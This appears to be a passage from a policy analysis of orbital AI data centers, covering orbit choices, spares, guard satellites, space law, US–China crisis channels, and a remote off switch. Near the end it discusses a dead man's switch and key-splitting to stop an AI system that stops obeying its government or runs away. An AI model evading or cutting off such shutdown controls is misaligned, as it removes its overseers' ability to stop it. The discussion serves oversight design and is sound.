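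Spreading satellites over several orbits reduces the share that a missile salvo or a single nuclear explosion can reach. But higher orbits cost more to reach and slow responses, because a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel to geostationary orbit and back. Medium orbits pass through natural radiation belts, so chips there would need more shielding. Operators could instead use low orbital planes outside the dawn-dusk band, but satellites there would spend about a third of their time in shadow and need 50% more solar panel area, plus batteries. American missile-warning satellites fly in geostationary orbit, so a weapon approaching a data center there might seem to be approaching them.

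Debris lasts for less time in lower orbits, and the FCC has so far accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km. But lower orbits also reduce the harm an attacker does to itself. In the earlier example, a debris loss of 40 for each state raised the threshold to 29 percent. If lower orbits cut that loss to 10, the threshold would fall to 19 percent. Low satellites are also easier for missiles to reach, and they need more fuel because the air is thicker. Lower orbits would therefore help everyone recover from a war but might make one slightly more likely.

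Spares shorten how long an attack keeps computing power offline, and they cost about $1 billion for the 300 satellites in the earlier illustration. Spares already in orbit can take over quickly, but a software attack or a nuclear explosion could disable them along with the rest. Spares on the ground would survive, but they depend on launch sites and their chips go out of date in storage. A rival that couldn't afford enough missiles to keep up might turn to hacking or nuclear weapons instead.

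### Separating military from commercial satellites

*Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) reports that China's arms control paper of November 2025 objects to using commercial space activities to intervene in other countries' wars. Governments could address this objection by keeping military work off commercial data centers. An enemy would then have less reason to attack those data centers, and a government that lost some of them would have less reason to fear for its missile defenses.

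SpaceX serves both kinds of customer. Wolfe (2026) reports in *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI* that the Space Force awarded the company nearly $2.3 billion for a military data network two days before it won the May 2026 contract for tracking satellites. One company could run both fleets, but each fleet would need its own satellites, software and control systems.

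Separating military from commercial work would cost the armed forces the protection of the larger fleet. If only the 21 or so AI1 satellites needed for missile tracking could do that work, about 21 hits would stop it, compared with almost 980 in the earlier example of a shared fleet. The military could avoid this by putting the processors on several hundred tracking satellites. Separation would still reassure a rival only if the rival believed it would last, and a government losing a war might well move military work onto commercial satellites.

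### Guards that look like attackers

Some companies want to arm satellites against attackers that come close. In August 2026, Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company that stores customers' data in space, hired the Polish startup Ares Shield in a deal worth up to $6 million. *Polish startup Ares Shield hired to protect data center satellites* (Wall, 2026) describes a module that attaches to the satellite it protects. Sensors and AI software scan for threats, such as an "inspector" satellite sent to steal data, and a microwave emitter can disable the intruder's electronics without creating debris.

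The British startup Shield Space proposes guards that fly separately, in swarms of up to 100 small laser-armed satellites, for less than £100 million, according to Piesing's *Drone warfare in space* (2026). The plan is at an early stage. Tech.eu's *Shield Space completes £2M raise to strengthen space security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had raised £2 million to support its first test flight in orbit.

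Governments have similar plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites* describes projects in Japan, France, India and Germany. Japan plans to launch a prototype by 2029. India began its project after a neighboring country's satellite reportedly came within a kilometer of an Indian satellite in 2024.

A guard satellite must be able to find a foreign satellite, get close to it or aim at it, and disable it. An attacker needs the same abilities, so a rival can't tell the two apart by their hardware. Their owners' descriptions don't distinguish them either. Germany wants bodyguard satellites and spaceplanes that can "inspect and effect an adversary's systems," and EnduroSat, Shield Space's partner, is developing a mothership for "autonomous interceptor spacecraft." Even an unarmed satellite can be ambiguous. Raju points out that a robotic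 arm that removes debris could also damage a working spacecraft.

A rival can't infer much about a guard's purpose from its position either, especially in the crowded dawn-dusk orbits. If a guard at 700 km drops by 10 km, it circles the Earth slightly faster and gains about 1,400 km a day on satellites at its old height. It could reach a target 10,000 km ahead in the same plane within about a week. Dropping and later returning to its original height would take a total speed change of only about 10 meters a second. A guard assigned to an American data center could therefore easily become a weapon against a Chinese one. Chinese planners would have to count it as a weapon, and in a crisis they might want to destroy it early.

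An emitter fixed to the satellite it protects is less threatening, because it can't pursue other satellites without taking an expensive data center along. But it could still fire by mistake. If foreign satellites came within range of a fleet's emitters 1,000 times a day, and the software misclassified one harmless pass in 100,000 as an attack, the fleet would disable a harmless satellite about every 100 days. Requiring a person to approve each shot would reduce the danger but might take too long against a real attacker.

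Raju notes that international law doesn't explicitly require a country to announce a close approach or keep its distance, so the guard might also fire at a satellite that had broken no clear rule. These guards would protect satellites from the slowest kind of physical attack, but they could do little against a missile, which arrives within minutes at several kilometers a second. They would also give rivals another reason to fear a fast attack.

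Rules about behavior could reduce this fear more than rules about hardware. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies moved from arguing about which objects count as weapons to discussing which actions are responsible. Radar can measure how close a guard comes, even if nobody can tell what it is for. In July 2026, Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* proposed that countries give notice of launches, maneuvers and close approaches, and not approach without consent. If a guard then left its post unannounced, that would at least be a warning. In the dawn-dusk orbits, though, countries would have to agree on distances small enough for their fleets to pass one another.

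### Test pledges and space law

In April 2022, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth. That December, in *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make the same pledge. Gizmodo reports that 155 countries voted in favor and nine against, including Russia and China, while India abstained. The resolution isn't legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). In *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, Sooi (2023) examined why far fewer governments made the pledge than voted for the resolution. The Secure World Foundation, which published the study, counted 37 countries that had made the pledge by October 2023, about a quarter of the number that had voted in favor.

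The Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) objected that the pledge would still let countries develop anti-satellite missiles, keep the ones they had, test them without destroying anything and use them in war. It said this would favor the countries that already had them. Russia had its own reasons to object, having destroyed a satellite in a test a year earlier, but it described the pledge accurately. The pledge prevents debris from peacetime tests and may leave a country new to these missiles less certain that they work. It does little to limit what Russia, China, India or the United States could do at the start of a war, since all four have already hit a satellite.

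The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves similar gaps. It forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it allows other weapons there, including those the United States announced in September 2026. It doesn't forbid missiles that attack satellites from the ground, and it provides no inspections to check whether a satellite carries a bomb. It does make governments responsible for their companies' activities in space, so the United States is responsible for Starmind.

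In April 2024, the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on countries not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that the council should oppose all weapons in space instead. Russia is still bound by the treaty, but the veto gave other governments more reason to doubt that it would comply. This doubt matters for orbital data centers because having spares and large numbers of satellites protects them less against a nuclear explosion than against any other attack.

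UN talks on an arms race in space are moving slowly. In 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on the subject. The United States opposed it because it mentioned a draft treaty from Russia and China. A working group has a mandate to meet for two weeks a year through 2028, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (Reitmann, 2026) lists destructive acts, close approaches, self-restraint and the protection of civilian services among the main subjects of the group's July 2026 session. SpaceX could launch many data centers before the group reaches any agreement.

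### Javed's proposals

Javed's Lowy Institute article proposes four measures for orbital data centers: settling their legal status in wartime, strengthening accountability for debris, requiring operators to keep services running through a cyberattack, and connecting governments with companies in a crisis.

Javed wants the satellites' legal status settled before companies deploy them, so that armies don't treat a purely civilian data center like one used to select targets. The UN's register of space objects could help, because countries can add details about what a satellite does. The Secure World Foundation suggests using it to mark satellites that provide essential civilian or humanitarian services. The label would be easy to add, but a government could also give it to satellites that its army secretly used. If a rival discovered this even once, it might stop trusting any of the labels.

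Holding attackers liable for debris would make an attack more expensive. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country pays for damage its space objects cause in orbit only if it was at fault. The owner of a damaged satellite would have to show whose fragment hit it and who was to blame, which may be impossible for pieces too small to track. Making the attacker pay for all the damage its debris causes would be fairer, but a government willing to start a war may not be deterred by having to pay later. Making operators pay regardless of fault would encourage them to fly lower, but it would also let an attacker leave its victim to pay for debris from the attack.

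Regulators could impose the service requirement through licenses, as the FCC already does with debris rules. The requirement would make satellites less valuable as targets, but operators would need backups and regular drills. Javed also wants operators to publish how many satellites they have, how well they can maneuver and which ground stations they depend on. Most of this information would help other operators avoid collisions, but a list of essential ground stations would also help saboteurs.

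### Crisis channels

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports that the two militaries held crisis-prevention talks in Washington on November 2 and 3.

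It is unclear whether the AI channel would cover an orbital data center that stopped working. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November there were no public rules on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for a country to report serious incidents involving its own AI models, but a country whose satellites had failed would more urgently want to ask whether the other side had attacked them.

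The rival's answer would help only if it came with evidence. In the earlier example, a suspicious pattern of failures during a crisis raised the estimated chance of an attack to 53 percent. If an innocent rival would always deny responsibility and a guilty one would deny it 70 percent of the time, a denial would lower the estimate only to 44 percent, still well above the 30 percent threshold for striking first. But if the rival sent technical data pointing to an accident, which an innocent country could do 80 percent of the time and a guilty one could fake 10 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to about 12 percent.

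Javed's proposal to include cloud providers and satellite operators is sensible because they would hold much of that data. Such a channel is inexpensive, but an attacker could use it to stall while its attack continued, and governments may neglect it once the publicity fades. China and the Philippines agreed in 2023 to set up a system for notifying each other of rocket launches. Debris from Chinese rockets kept landing in Philippine waters, and in August 2025 the Philippines was still asking for better notice.

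### A remote off switch

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who has also argued for ground-launched anti-satellite weapons as a deterrent, thinks governments should be able to switch off orbital data centers remotely. Without that ability, if an AI company or an AI system stopped obeying the government, officials might have to choose between relying on a court order and shooting down their own country's satellites. Leicht fears they would underreact to a serious danger or overreact to a small one. He wants the shutoff system in place before companies launch enough computing power to be dangerous.

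A cautious design would be a dead man's switch, which stops the chips unless they keep receiving permission from the ground to run. If an AI cut off contact with the ground, its chips would stop.

Leicht worries mainly that the switch would concentrate power, so he wants rules for its use before an unconstrained president or prime minister controls it. The switch could also become the best target in the constellation. A hacker who captured it could stop every satellite within minutes and without debris, which would otherwise be difficult because there are so many of them. With a dead man's switch, an attacker could do this without breaking in, by blocking the permission signal for as long as each permission lasts. Permission that lasted a month would help the satellites withstand a long attack, but it would also give a runaway AI a month to work.

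Dividing control among several people would make the shutdown switch safer. Suppose a shutdown needs three of five keys, and an enemy has a 5 percent chance of stealing each one. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is only about 0.1 percent. The chance is much higher if the same flaw affects every key. An enemy could also block a legitimate shutdown by disabling three of the keyholders. Engineers could divide the fleet into groups with different keys. The switch should stop only the AI chips, because a fleet that also stopped avoiding collisions would endanger everyone's satellites.

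A shutdown switch held by the American government might calm a rival that feared an accident, but not one that feared the American government. China would be more reassured if it held one of the keys, and Leicht thinks governments should develop such controls anyway for agreements between the two countries. Washington probably wouldn't agree to let China shut down the fleet alone. But if China needed American consent, it couldn't use its key to stop a project that Washington supported.

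### What the three views could agree on

People who hold any of the three views should be able to accept backups for hospitals, banks and other essential services. Backups make an attack less rewarding and a constellation more resilient, and they make it easier to disrupt a dangerous AI project without hurting bystanders. All three groups should also be able to accept crisis channels and advance notice of close approaches, because even supporters of MAIM need rivals to distinguish sabotage from an accident.

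The test pledge would attract nearly as much support, except from people who want smaller countries to build anti-satellite missiles, since those countries would have trouble proving that untested weapons worked. Separating military from commercial satellites would appeal to those who worry about escalation and to supporters of MAIM, who want ordinary services left alone. People who rely on having many satellites for protection might prefer to let military work move around a big commercial fleet.

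Spares, higher orbits and guards would cause the sharpest dispute. People who trust resilience would want more spares and higher orbits, while supporters of MAIM would worry that a constellation nobody could disable would let its owner take reckless risks. Those who think exposed satellites invite attack would welcome the spares but distrust the guards. Supporters of MAIM might accept a remote off switch in place of missiles if rivals had some control over it, but that is the condition the satellites' owner would be most likely to refuse.
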